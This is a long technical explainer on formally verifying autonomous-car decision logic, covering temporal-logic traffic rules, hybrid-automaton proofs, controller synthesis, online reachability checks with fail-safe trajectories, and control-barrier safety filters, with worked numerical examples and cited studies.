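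RSS partly answers this objection. If another driver fails to respond properly, the autonomous car must take evasive action whenever it can do so without endangering anyone else. When planning that action, the car assumes that the other driver will keep the same acceleration or, if braking, will continue to a stop. This rule should prevent some crashes that would be the other driver's fault, but it does not establish how many.

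The physics also shows how bad a crash would be when an assumption fails. Suppose the rear car in the first example keeps its 40-metre gap, but the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car has been accelerating and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 17 km/h. If a fallen boulder stops the front car dead, the impact is at about 51 km/h. A rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² would stop in 38 metres and avoid both crashes. The rule gives some protection outside its assumptions because the gap is calculated for the rear car's weakest braking.

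Turning the rule into a risk bound requires one more number, which is how often the assumptions fail:

P(collision) = P(an assumption fails) × P(collision, given that it fails)

This holds if the proof rules out collisions whenever the assumptions are true. Suppose oncoming drivers break the assumptions in one left turn in 10,000, and one in a hundred of those cases ends in a collision. The risk is then 10⁻⁶ per turn, nearly seven times the limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The limit would be met only if the assumptions failed in at most 15 turns in a million. The proof does not establish how often the assumptions fail, so engineers have to get that rate from data on how people drive.

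### Traffic law as formulas

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff argue in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law. They also cite German figures for 2019, when following too closely caused 16.1% of car accidents, mistakes over priority 17.6%, and turning, reversing and pulling out 18.9%. Most crashes in the last two groups happen at junctions, where a driver has to know far more than how to keep a safe distance.

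Temporal logic is a common way to make such rules precise. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always", F for "at some point in the future" and U for "until". Mehdipour and colleagues give this example:

G(pedestrian on road → (slow down U pedestrian on pavement))

Linear temporal logic can express the rule that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. It covers only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds clock time, so a rule can require the car to stop within five seconds.

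Maierhofer and colleagues used metric temporal logic to translate the German rules for junctions, drawing on the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. Their rule for turning left, slightly simplified, is:

G((car turns left ∧ other car is oncoming and goes straight ∧ car lacks priority) → (car stays out of the junction ∨ G(car does not endanger the other)))

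Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The hard part is "endanger", which German law leaves to judgement. Maierhofer and colleagues replace it with three conditions:

- While the turning car is in the other car's path, the other car must not be due to reach the shared area within 1 second.
- While the turning car is there, the other car must not be braking at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres of it.
- While the other car is in the shared area, the turning car must not enter within half a second.

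The left turn in the running example takes 4 seconds and the oncoming car arrives after 5, which leaves exactly the 1-second minimum. If the oncoming car is travelling at 15 m/s, which is within the sensors' error, it arrives after 4.7 seconds and the turn breaks the rule. The stopping-distance test with the European figures would still allow the turn, since a car at 15 m/s can stop in 60 metres. That test assumes the oncoming driver will brake, while the German rule is meant to stop the turning car from forcing anyone to brake.

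The formula doesn't fully achieve this. A driver who brakes firmly 40 metres away and then coasts the last 15 metres does not count as endangered, provided the time gaps are long enough. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the 15-metre threshold, like the others, for their tests.

In recorded traffic at two German junctions, almost all drivers obeyed the priority and left-turn rules, but only about 90% obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of the rest rolled slowly over the line. This suggests that the left-turn formula matches normal driving, but it cannot show that the formula would catch a rare dangerous turn. The rules also assume a clear view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists, so they do not cover a hidden motorcycle or a person about to step into the crosswalk.

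An earlier paper by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for motorways, using German regulations, court decisions and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Translating each country's law by hand is slow. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) presents a method for translating rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Any such translation needs checking against the law, because a mistake in the formula would affect every proof that used it.

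Other recent work concentrates on rules about where vehicles are as well as when things happen. *MakSafe* (2026) is a framework for writing such road safety rules and checking whether vehicles comply with them. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide a motorway into a grid of cells and let formulas refer to particular vehicles by name. A formula can state, for example, that another car is always in the cell directly in front of ours. Their software searches for sequences of moves that satisfy such formulas in following, crossing, overtaking and platooning scenarios. They recommend the software for work done in advance, such as generating test cases. A grid makes the search manageable, but it can't distinguish a 22-metre gap from a 40-metre gap unless the cells are small.

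### How close a rule is to being broken

A true-or-false formula gives the same result for a turn made with a hundredth of a second to spare and one made with three seconds. Signal temporal logic, which Mehdipour and colleagues found to be the preferred logic for road rules, also has a measure called robustness. It is positive when the car satisfies the rule and negative when the car breaks it, and its size shows by how much.

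For a speed limit, robustness is the smallest value of the limit minus the car's speed during the trip. A car that peaks at 47 km/h in a 50 km/h zone scores 3, and one that peaks at 53 scores −3. For the 1-second rule in the left turn, the score is the time to spare minus 1 second. Turning now scores 0 if the oncoming car is travelling at 14 m/s and about −0.3 if it is travelling at 15. Waiting for a 7-second gap would score 2. A rule that joins conditions with "and" takes the lowest of their scores, and one that joins them with "or" takes the highest.

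Because robustness is a number, a planner can try to maximise it. But before combining scores in metres and seconds, somebody has to decide how many metres of clearance are equal to a second of time. Otherwise, one score may be the lowest only because of its units. Robustness also isn't a probability, so a turn with 0.5 seconds to spare in front of a driver who is speeding up may be riskier than one with 0.2 seconds to spare in front of a bus moving at a steady speed.

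### When rules conflict

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, argue that proving an autonomous car "correct" is infeasible because nobody can define the word. In their example, a car at a red light drives through it to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind, and harms nobody. Whether that was correct depends on how much it endangered people nearby and on which exceptions the rules allow, and people will disagree about both. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a dangerous event instead.

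Ranking the rules answers part of this objection. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used on its cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly a possible outcome violates it, and the rules have an order of priority. For the truck example, with invented figures and "avoid collisions" ranked above "obey the red light", the comparison might look like this:

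| Action | Collision speed | Time in the junction on red |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the line | 12 m/s | 0 s |
| Drive straight across | 0 m/s | 3 s |
| Turn right | 0 m/s | 1 s |

Staying at the line is the worst option because it breaks the more important rule. The other two options tie on collisions, so the car uses the red-light rule to choose between them and turns right. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this kind of rule ordering to plan the car's path.

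Ranking the rules makes a yes-or-no test possible again. In the test Mehdipour and colleagues describe, a path fails if the car could have taken another that broke only lower-ranked rules. Staying at the line fails, and both ways through the junction pass. People still have to agree on the ranking, and Mehdipour and colleagues report no consensus on how far autonomous cars should follow ranked rules. O'Kelly and colleagues are therefore right that correctness depends on value judgements, but a ranking lets people make and record those judgements before a crash.

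Uncertainty causes a harder problem. In the table, two actions tie at exactly zero, but a real car would estimate a slightly different chance of a collision for each. If the top rule is to minimise that chance, the lower rules almost never matter. The car could run a red light to lower its estimated chance of a collision by one in a billion. Designers can avoid this by treating all risks below some limit as equal, but then they have to choose that limit, just as they would have to choose a risk bound.

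Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, use costs instead of a strict ranking. Each type of violation has a cost, and the cost shrinks by a fixed factor for every time step until the violation happens:

R = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ × cost at step t

The factor γ is less than 1, so events further in the future count for less. Qi and colleagues chose this because human drivers pay more attention to dangers that are near or severe, and they tested the method in three simulated traffic scenarios. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1,000, running a red light has a cost of 10, γ is 0.9 and there are ten steps a second. A crash one second away counts as 349 and running the light at the next step counts as 9, so the car runs the light to escape the truck. A crash six seconds away counts as 1.8, so the car would wait at the line until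 the truck was closer, when it might be too late to escape.

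## Proving the decision logic before the car drives

Once engineers have a specification, they can try to prove, before the car goes on the road, that the controller satisfies it in every sequence of events their model allows. A test drive covers only one sequence at a time. The model has to describe both the controller's sudden choices, such as leaving a lane, and the cars' smooth movement between those choices. A hybrid automaton is a mathematical model that combines the two.

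### A lane change as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, one for each thing the controller can be doing. Within a mode, differential equations describe how positions and speeds change. A guard is the condition for switching from one mode to another, and a reset can change some values at the switch, for example by restarting a clock. The model also needs a set of starting states, which can allow for errors in the car's estimate of its own position.

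Take an autonomous car driving at 20 m/s in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind a lorry travelling at 15 m/s. In the left lane another car is approaching from behind at somewhere between 20 and 25 m/s, and the model assumes that its driver never brakes. Let h be the gap to the lorry and g the gap to the car behind. With invented figures, the automaton could look like this:

| Mode | Motion | Guard |
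|---|---|---|
| Follow | Stays in the right lane at 20 m/s | To Change if h is between 25 and 40 m and g is at least 25 m; to Wait if h falls to 25 m first |
| Change | Moves into the left lane over 4 seconds, still at 20 m/s | To Pass on reaching the centre of the left lane |
| Pass | Accelerates at 2 m/s² to 25 m/s, then holds that speed | None |
| Wait | Slows to 15 m/s behind the lorry | None |

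The unsafe set contains every state in which g has fallen to zero while part of the autonomous car is in the left lane, or h has fallen to zero while part of it is in the right lane. To verify the controller, engineers compute the reachable set, which is every state the automaton can get into, and check whether it overlaps the unsafe set.

The other car gains at most 5 metres a second, so if the lane change starts with g at 25 metres, g is between 5 and 25 metres when the change ends. The autonomous car is then still up to 5 m/s slower, and in the worst case the two collide 1.4 seconds into Pass. If the engineers had ended the scenario when the car reached the left lane, they would have missed this collision and proved the 25-metre guard safe. The other car can gain 20 metres during the change and another 6.25 metres while the autonomous car speeds up, so the guard has to require more than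 26.25 metres, or more than 29.25 if the sensors can misjudge the gap by 3 metres.

### The Pennsylvania tools

Arithmetic is enough for this example because the cars follow straight lines at simple speeds, but curved roads and realistic steering need software. *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, had already applied hybrid automata to an autonomous vehicle, though Rodionova and colleagues describe the model as very simplified.

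Earlier researchers usually analysed the decision rules separately from the trajectory planner, and they divided the road into grid cells. A coarse grid needs a buffer around each obstacle, which makes many workable plans look unsafe, and a fine grid has too many cells to analyse. The first Pennsylvania tool, APEX, instead analyses the rules and the planner together and uses a planner that produces smooth paths. O'Kelly and colleagues said that it needed no simplified version of either controller.

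O'Kelly and colleagues' 2017 toolchain handled more traffic. It included five scenarios from a set of 36 that they say account for over 95% of accidents in the United States, and they reported three of the five in detail. That percentage is based on human drivers' crashes, so it does not show what share of an autonomous car's future crashes the 36 scenarios would cover, let alone the five.

The toolchain uses two programs, S-TaLiRo and dReach. S-TaLiRo searches for violations by simulating the scenario from many starting states, using the robustness score of each run to select the next state. If a violation exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the search continues, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. dReach covers all the starting states at once. A "safe" result proves that the model has no violation from any of them. A "δ-unsafe" result means that a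 change of size δ in the model's motion could lead to a crash, and O'Kelly and colleagues argue that engineers should treat such a design as unsafe.

In the T-junction scenario, the autonomous car stops at a stop sign, waits for a gap and turns right onto the main road. One early crash occurred because the other car was modelled so that it could accelerate into the back of the autonomous car after the turn. O'Kelly and colleagues removed this crash by ending the scenario whenever it happened, because the driver behind would be liable. Their proof therefore doesn't cover these rear-end collisions, which can still injure passengers.

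The controller caused the next crash. Its guard checked only how long the car had waited and how large the gap was, so the car pulled out in front of another car that was accelerating. O'Kelly and colleagues added the other car's speed to the guard and ran dReach again.

| Controller | Other car's starting position | Noise in its motion | Answer | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exactly 10 m | None | δ-unsafe | 84 s |
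| Corrected | Exactly 10 m | Speed | Safe | 42 s |
| Corrected | 9 to 11 m | Speed and position | Safe | 542 s |

Allowing for two metres of uncertainty and some extra noise made the proof take 13 times as long, with only one other car in the scene.

The motorway on-ramp was much harder for dReach. The car used a standard cruise controller designed for straight roads, and on the curved ramp it kept switching between holding its speed and holding its distance. S-TaLiRo found the flaw within 8 seconds, while dReach took more than five hours to reach the same result. A thousand simulated runs then suggested that the car was safe on longer ramps, with a goal point 39 to 50 metres ahead, and dReach proved it safe under those conditions in about three minutes. Together, the two programs can therefore find conditions in which a controller is safe, which helps define an operational design domain.

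Tests with S-TaLiRo showed that, on a motorway with two other cars, the autonomous car could run into the back of one of them on a bend with a 100-metre radius. The controller measured the gap in a straight line and reacted too weakly. After the team strengthened the reaction and lengthened the target gap, 10,000 runs produced no violation and the cars always stayed at least 5.5 metres apart. These tests are good evidence that the correction worked, but they are not a proof.

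The toolchain also replaced the car's trajectory planner with a neural network. The planner finds each path by solving an optimisation problem, which a hybrid automaton cannot express and dReach cannot handle. O'Kelly and colleagues solved the problem in advance for many goal points in front of the car, then trained the network to produce a similar path for any goal point. The proofs cover a car that follows the network's paths. To extend them to a car that runs the original planner, engineers would have to bound the difference between the network's paths and the planner's, and include it in the model.

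Rodionova and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published a fuller version of the control software as a challenge for verification tools. It used a similar network in place of the planner and described the car's motion with seven variables. They wrote that dReach could not handle it in full generality.

### Proof with an invariant

Each dReach proof applies only to the ranges of numbers that engineers enter. A deductive proof works with symbols, so one proof can cover every speed and every braking strength. The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for this kind of reasoning about hybrid systems. In this logic, writing a program in square brackets before a condition means that the condition holds after every possible run of the program. Symbolaris' *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, a web page by Platzer's group, gives this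 example, in which llc is a lane controller, f the following car and l the leading car:

safelyBehind(f, l) → [llc] safelyBehind(f, l)

If the follower starts safely behind the leader, it stays safely behind, whatever the controller does. The group extended this kind of proof to a street with any number of cars, including those that join from on-ramps or other lanes. The model leaves out human drivers, because every car in it uses the verified cruise control. O'Kelly and colleagues also objected that the cruise control work covered only straight roads and was very conservative, with a spacing of at least 291 feet (89 metres).

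*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) applies the logic to the decision and control module of a car that stays in its lane. A nominal controller proposes an acceleration, and a simpler safety controller either accepts it or brakes as hard as possible. Only the safety controller needs a proof, so the nominal controller can be as complicated as its designers like. The car must have stopped by the time it reaches a critical position, such as the back of a stationary vehicle.

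The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every pass through the control loop preserves, and that guarantees safety. With D as the distance left, v as the speed and b as the hardest braking, the invariant is:

D ≥ v² ÷ 2b

The right-hand side is the car's braking distance, so when D reaches zero the speed must be zero too. The loop preserves the condition because the safety controller looks ahead to its next decision, at most T seconds away. It accepts a proposal only if D is at least the RSS safe gap behind a stationary car, with T as the response time and a as the car's maximum acceleration:

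D ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² ÷ 2b

Otherwise it brakes at b, and the braking distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance left. At 15 m/s, with a at 2 m/s² and b at 5 m/s², the braking distance is 22.5 metres. The safety controller steps in with 24.6 metres left if it decides every tenth of a second, and with about 33 metres left if it decides every half second.

Selvaraj and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, and then tried a less cautious version that used the requested acceleration instead of the maximum. The obvious formula for this version was wrong. For example, a car might be moving at 1 m/s with 0.2 metres left, a request to brake at 2 m/s² and one second until the next decision. The formula gives a required distance of only 0.1 metres because it has the car rolling backwards for the last half-second, so the controller accepts the request.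 But the car needs 0.25 metres to stop, and it ends up 5 centimetres past the limit.

They corrected the formula and proved the new version. They also found that the faulty version becomes provable if the model checks the car's position only at the end of each cycle. KeYmaera X would then have certified an unsafe controller, because the error was in the model, not the logic.

Proofs can also help engineers choose between safe designs. Selvaraj and colleagues proved, for all values of the parameters, that the corrected version never intervenes earlier than their most cautious design. This matters because a controller that often brakes hard for no good reason is unpleasant to ride in.

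Writing the proofs forced the three researchers to state assumptions that a designer might otherwise have left unsaid:

- The car never rolls backwards, which rules out some steep and slippery roads.
- The car carries out each requested acceleration exactly, without delay.
- The software that assesses the scene reports every critical position while the car can still stop before it. At 100 km/h, with braking at 5 m/s², that means at least 77 metres away.

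Because of the last assumption, the proof does not cover a child who runs out ten metres ahead. It also covers only acceleration and braking within a lane. Selvaraj and colleagues found the invariants by hand and left delays, disturbances and steering for future work.

Even a correct model can differ from the code that runs in the car, for example because computers round numbers. Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues therefore used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a motion planner correct in both its logic and its arithmetic. Their proof does not settle whether the models of the car and its surroundings are accurate. More recently, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proved that no collisions occur over unlimited time in a model of motorway driving, and examined what this implies for a car controlled by a neural network.

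### Building the controller from its requirements

When a proof fails, the tool shows engineers a sequence of events that breaks a rule, but they have to find and fix the cause themselves. Synthesis avoids this step. Engineers write the requirements and a model of the surroundings, and software constructs a controller that meets the requirements, if one exists. *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle* (Krook, Kianfar and Fabian, 2020) compares two ways of doing this.

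Supervisory control theory divides events into those the controller can prevent and those it cannot. In the lane-change example, the controller decides whether to move left but cannot stop the other car from speeding up. The software starts with every possible behaviour and deletes the collisions. It then deletes every state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a deleted one, such as being halfway across with a fast car close behind. It repeats this until there is nothing more to delete, always keeping a way for the car to finish its task. The resulting controller restricts the car as little as possible, but it does not choose among the actions that remain.

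Reactive synthesis treats driving as a game in which the controller and its surroundings take turns. The software looks for a strategy that achieves the guarantees whatever the surroundings do, as long as they keep to the stated assumptions:

assumptions about the surroundings → guarantees by the controller

A formula of this form is true whenever its left side is false, so if another driver breaks an assumption, the formula alone no longer requires anything of the car.

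Krook and colleagues used supervisory control and reactive synthesis to each build a planner for a research vehicle that drives from one car park to another. The planner has to request and activate paths, and start a safe stop if something fails. Each method took less than a second. Supervisory control produced a planner with 116 states, compared with 73 for reactive synthesis.

These small numbers depend on a very simple model: the vehicle is either stopped or driving, and the planner has no information about its position or speed. Including paths of varying length created so many states that synthesis became intractable. The planner can therefore guarantee that a safe stop starts only after a failure, but the controller below it would be mostly responsible for meeting a requirement such as "do not crash".

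Errors in the requirements also survived. Krook and colleagues wanted emergency braking only when no gentler safe stop was available, but their formulas allowed it in other cases too. The mistake was visible in the supervisory planner, which offered both options after a sensor failure. The reactive planner always happened to pick the gentler stop, so inspecting it might not have revealed the problem. At one point the reactive planner also stopped the vehicle by deleting its path, as if it had no stopping distance. The software searches for any way to satisfy the formulas, and they did not rule this out, so the researchers had to add a rule against it.

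### Why proof has not become a general method

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it can reach its unsafe set. A hybrid automaton can imitate any computer program by storing the program's numbers as positions, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any program ever stops, which is impossible. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the same reason for the limits on proving software correct. Engineers can still prove properties of particular controllers, as the T-junction and the in-lane module show, but they cannot count on a tool to decide whether the next design is safe. dReach is guaranteed to give an answer only because it may return "δ-unsafe" for a safe system with a thin margin.

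Finite models avoid this problem, but their number of states grows exponentially with the number of road users. Suppose an engineer records each road user's position to the nearest metre along 200 metres of road, its speed in 30 steps and which of three lanes it is in. That makes 18,000 states for one road user, 324 million for two and about 2 × 10²¹ for five. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes techniques that skip equivalent states or represent many states with one formula. These techniques have extended the reach of tools that check finite models by orders of magnitude, but the growth remains exponential and the performance of the formula-based methods can be brittle.

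Published examples are accordingly small. *Lane change maneuver for autonomous vehicles* (Kekatos, Heß and Frehse, 2018) proposes a test problem with four cooperating, fully autonomous vehicles. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* checks a behavioural planner on a motorway with three straight lanes, and measures every position relative to the autonomous car so that the check does not depend on where the car is along the road. *Verse* (2026) presents a tool for scenarios with several agents. A city junction with pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans is a much larger problem.

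*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 on robots of all kinds, including cars. Model checking, which explores every state of a finite model, appeared in 130 of them, theorem proving in 18 and controller synthesis in 15. The search terms named model checking and theorem proving but not every alternative, so these proportions are only a rough guide. Of the 181 papers, 117 described the robot as a set of states and transitions and only 12 used differential equations, so most of this work leaves out the continuous motion that determines whether a car fits through a gap.

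The survey found 31 papers that applied formal methods to a machine-learning component, with no more than six published in any year. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes verification against realistic disturbances as largely unexplored for networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands.

The model also has to match the car. Krook and colleagues point out that if engineers change the software without updating the model, the proof is no longer valid, and keeping the two consistent was difficult even for their small planner. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that accurate models are often unavailable, and that those that exist tend to be either too simple to be complete or too complex to use. It reviews a few hundred articles on methods that work from recorded data instead. Data cannot include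 everything a system might do, so these methods need further assumptions, such as that similar starting states lead to similar outcomes, or they give guarantees that hold only with a stated level of confidence.

Even with better models and faster tools, these proofs would not provide a risk bound. The PRECISE Center set out to provide quantitative bounds on the safety of the decision controller, but dReach returns only "yes" or "no". In the lane-change example, it returns "yes" for a guard of 27 metres if no car in the left lane exceeds 25 m/s. It returns "no" if some cars travel at 30 m/s, whether they are one in a million or half of all cars. No minimum gap would be safe with the faster cars, because the autonomous car never exceeds 25 m/s in Pass and a driver who never brakes would always catch up with it. If engineers let it accelerate to 30 m/s, the guard would have to require a gap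 of more than 65 metres, and the autonomous car would often be stuck behind the lorry because of a driver it may never meet.

The model can also include probabilities. Samari and colleagues explain that, for systems with random behaviour, verification means computing the probability that the system satisfies its specification, and synthesis means finding the controller that maximises this probability. Engineers need a probability for each thing that can happen next, including how often a car in the left lane is travelling at 30 m/s.

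## Checking each decision while the car drives

A proof made before the drive has to cover every situation the car might meet. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe a scene with 63 numbers: four for each of ten other road users, three for each of five lanes and eight for the car. They estimate that if each number can take 20 values, there are 20⁶³ situations, or about 10⁸², more than the number of atoms in the universe.

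Online verification checks only the scene the car is in. The car's computer uses the measured positions and speeds of nearby road users to check each path the planner proposes, and it has a few hundredths of a second for each check. Because the car is already moving when a check fails, the method must also supply a safe alternative.

*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the approach in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) then developed it further, partly with BMW.

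### Predicting every legal motion

The software first computes an occupancy set for each road user, which contains every place that road user could be at each moment over the next few seconds. The set starts from a range of positions and speeds, to allow for measurement error, and grows according to assumed limits on how the road user can move. Pek and colleagues use four limits for vehicles: a maximum acceleration, no driving backwards, no accelerating above a set speed, and no moving into a lane with the opposite driving direction. If a driver breaks one of these limits, the software drops it for that driver.

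The software also computes the space that the autonomous car itself will occupy, including small deviations from its planned path. The path passes if, at every moment t up to the end of the plan, the two sets do not overlap:

O_car(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅

In the left turn from the opening section, the oncoming car is measured at 70 metres away and 14 m/s, with errors of up to 3 metres and 1 m/s, and the turn takes 4 seconds. Suppose the prediction allows for drivers accelerating at 5 m/s² until they are 20% above a 50 km/h limit. In the worst case, the oncoming car starts 67 metres away at 15 m/s and arrives after 4.04 seconds, so the turn passes the check by only 0.04 seconds.

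For about the first second, the turning car can still brake before it reaches the oncoming lane, so it can move off and check again. If the other driver has held 14 m/s, the oncoming car is 56 metres away after that second. With the same errors, it could arrive in 3.2 seconds at the earliest, and the turn needs another 3 seconds. The margin has grown from 0.04 to 0.2 seconds because the other driver did not accelerate during that second. If the other driver had accelerated, the check would have failed while the turning car could still stop.

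### A way out at every step

If the software checked long plans against every legal motion of other drivers, it would reject most plans, because the occupancy sets grow quickly. A car that may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second and in a 45-metre stretch after three, not counting its own length. The software therefore lets an ordinary planner propose a comfortable path based on what other drivers will probably do, and checks only the first part of that path against every legal motion.

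It then attaches a fail-safe trajectory to the end of that first part. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff start this backup at the last moment from which the car can still avoid a collision. The car may follow a path only if its first part and backup have both passed.

The backup has to end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place, or following a vehicle at a distance that allows the car to stop behind it or swerve into a free lane. Swerving can need a much smaller gap than stopping. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the front one can brake at 8 m/s² but the rear one only at 6 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the rear car needs a gap of 20.5 metres to stop safely. If the next lane is free and the rear car can swerve at 8 m/s²,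 a gap of 6.1 metres is enough.

The argument that the car stays safe is an induction:

1. At the start the car is standing still, and it stays there until a path passes the check.
2. Suppose the car is driving a path that has passed. The planner now proposes a new one.
3. If the new path passes, the car switches to it. If it fails, or the computer does not finish in time, the car continues on the old path, including its backup.

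The car therefore has a checked way out after every step. Step 3 works because the old check covered every legal motion of the other road users, so their legal motions since then cannot invalidate it. Step 3 fails if something appears that the old check did not include, such as a cyclist the sensors had missed.

As with the safety controller in the in-lane proof, only the checking layer needs certification, so engineers could change the planner, or use machine learning in it, without repeating the proof. Pek and colleagues also propose storing the latest backup plan in a second memory, so the car can still carry it out after a computer fault.

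A decision controller can use the same idea before any path exists. *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) computes a backward reachable set, which contains every state from which the car can still reach a target such as the next lane or a stop line. The controller orders a manoeuvre only if the car is inside that set and can avoid the other vehicles. If the lane the car needs before a junction is full, the controller switches to a backup route in time. Ahn and colleagues proved that the car stays safe and reaches its destination, and tested the controller on small car-like robots. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a 2024 paper on choosing between behaviours, lets the car use a behaviour only if it provides both a planned path and a fail-safe path.

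### What the tests found

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a study of the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the team built a virtual test environment from data recorded on drives in Munich. The software looked three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not worsen its driving.

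Pek and Althoff's own road tests give more detail. In 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, the car always stayed safe. Three of the set-ups were:

- A deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and wove from side to side towards a foam car. The backup braked, and the car stopped just in front of it.
- A simulated car cut in and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder.
- A foam pedestrian stood beside the lane, and the software simulated it stepping out at 1.5 m/s. The BMW swerved into the next lane and then stopped.

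The checks took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds, fast enough for a planner that produces 20 paths a second. Each event was staged with one main hazard, and the software knew the limits on how that hazard could move. The experiments therefore show that a real car can follow the backup paths, but they give little evidence of how often the assumptions fail in traffic.

To find out how often the method would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019, and ran the software on the recordings afterwards. They reported the drive with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed (1.6%), for these reasons:

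| Reason | Failed checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain picture of the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver found no backup although the situation was safe | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the map | 7 | No |

The drives averaged 23 minutes, so if the checks were evenly spaced, the 54 unjustified failures add up to about 12 seconds of driving. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. The largest group of unjustified failures came from junctions, where the software expected oncoming cars to turn across the BMW's path without giving way. The human driver had priority along most of the route, so a route with more complicated junctions could produce many more false alarms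 until engineers add rules for giving way.

The recordings cannot show whether the method would have prevented a crash, because the human was in control and the software did not intervene. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues tested a different fallback controller, with its own formal proof, on a vehicle one-fifth the size of a car. They found that it significantly reduced the number of collisions in difficult simulations.

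### Filters that adjust a single action

Online verification accepts or rejects a path. A safety filter based on a control barrier function can instead adjust a single command, such as the acceleration for the next tenth of a second. Engineers choose a function B that is zero or positive whenever the car is safe. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field, state the condition that each command must meet:

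B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(present state)

The number γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the remaining margin the car may use in one step. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's command. If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, B can be the margin from the in-lane proof, D − v² ÷ 2b, which is the distance left minus the braking distance. If the car is 30 metres away at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², its braking distance is 22.5 metres and B is 7.5. With γ at 0.1, B must still be at least 6.75 a tenth of a second later. The planner's command to hold the speed would reduce B to 6, so the filter changes it to braking at about 2.5 m/s². With γ at 0.5, B may fall to 3.75, so the filter does not change the command. A smaller γ therefore makes the car brake earlier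 and more gently.

Suppose a load falls off a trailer and lands 20 metres ahead of the car, so that B immediately drops to −2.5. With γ at 0.1, the condition requires B to be at least −2.25, but full braking only keeps it at −2.5, so no command satisfies the condition. Even with full braking, the car will hit the load at about 18 km/h. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, and the falling load put it in an unsafe one.

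Finding a valid B is easy for one stationary obstacle and hard in traffic. Zheng and colleagues describe two ways round this:

- Engineers can fix a backup policy, such as braking in lane, and count a state as safe only if that policy works from there. This guarantees that the filter always has an acceptable command while the model holds, but it rules out states from which a different manoeuvre would have worked.
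- Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set by solving an equation for the worst behaviour of everyone else. Exact solutions become impractical at about five variables, and the resulting policy tends to be very cautious. Neural networks can approximate the answer, but proving that the approximation is safe remains an open problem.

### A small checker and a certificate

A filter or a checking layer is useful only if engineers can trust it more than the planner it supervises. The Simplex architecture therefore runs a complicated controller alongside a simple, carefully verified one. The simple controller takes over when the system is about to leave the region from which it can still recover. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

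*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains that the checker has to be small because proving code correct takes so much work. Verifying the 10,000 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Pek and colleagues' prototype modules are a few thousand lines long, which is small enough to attempt such a proof.

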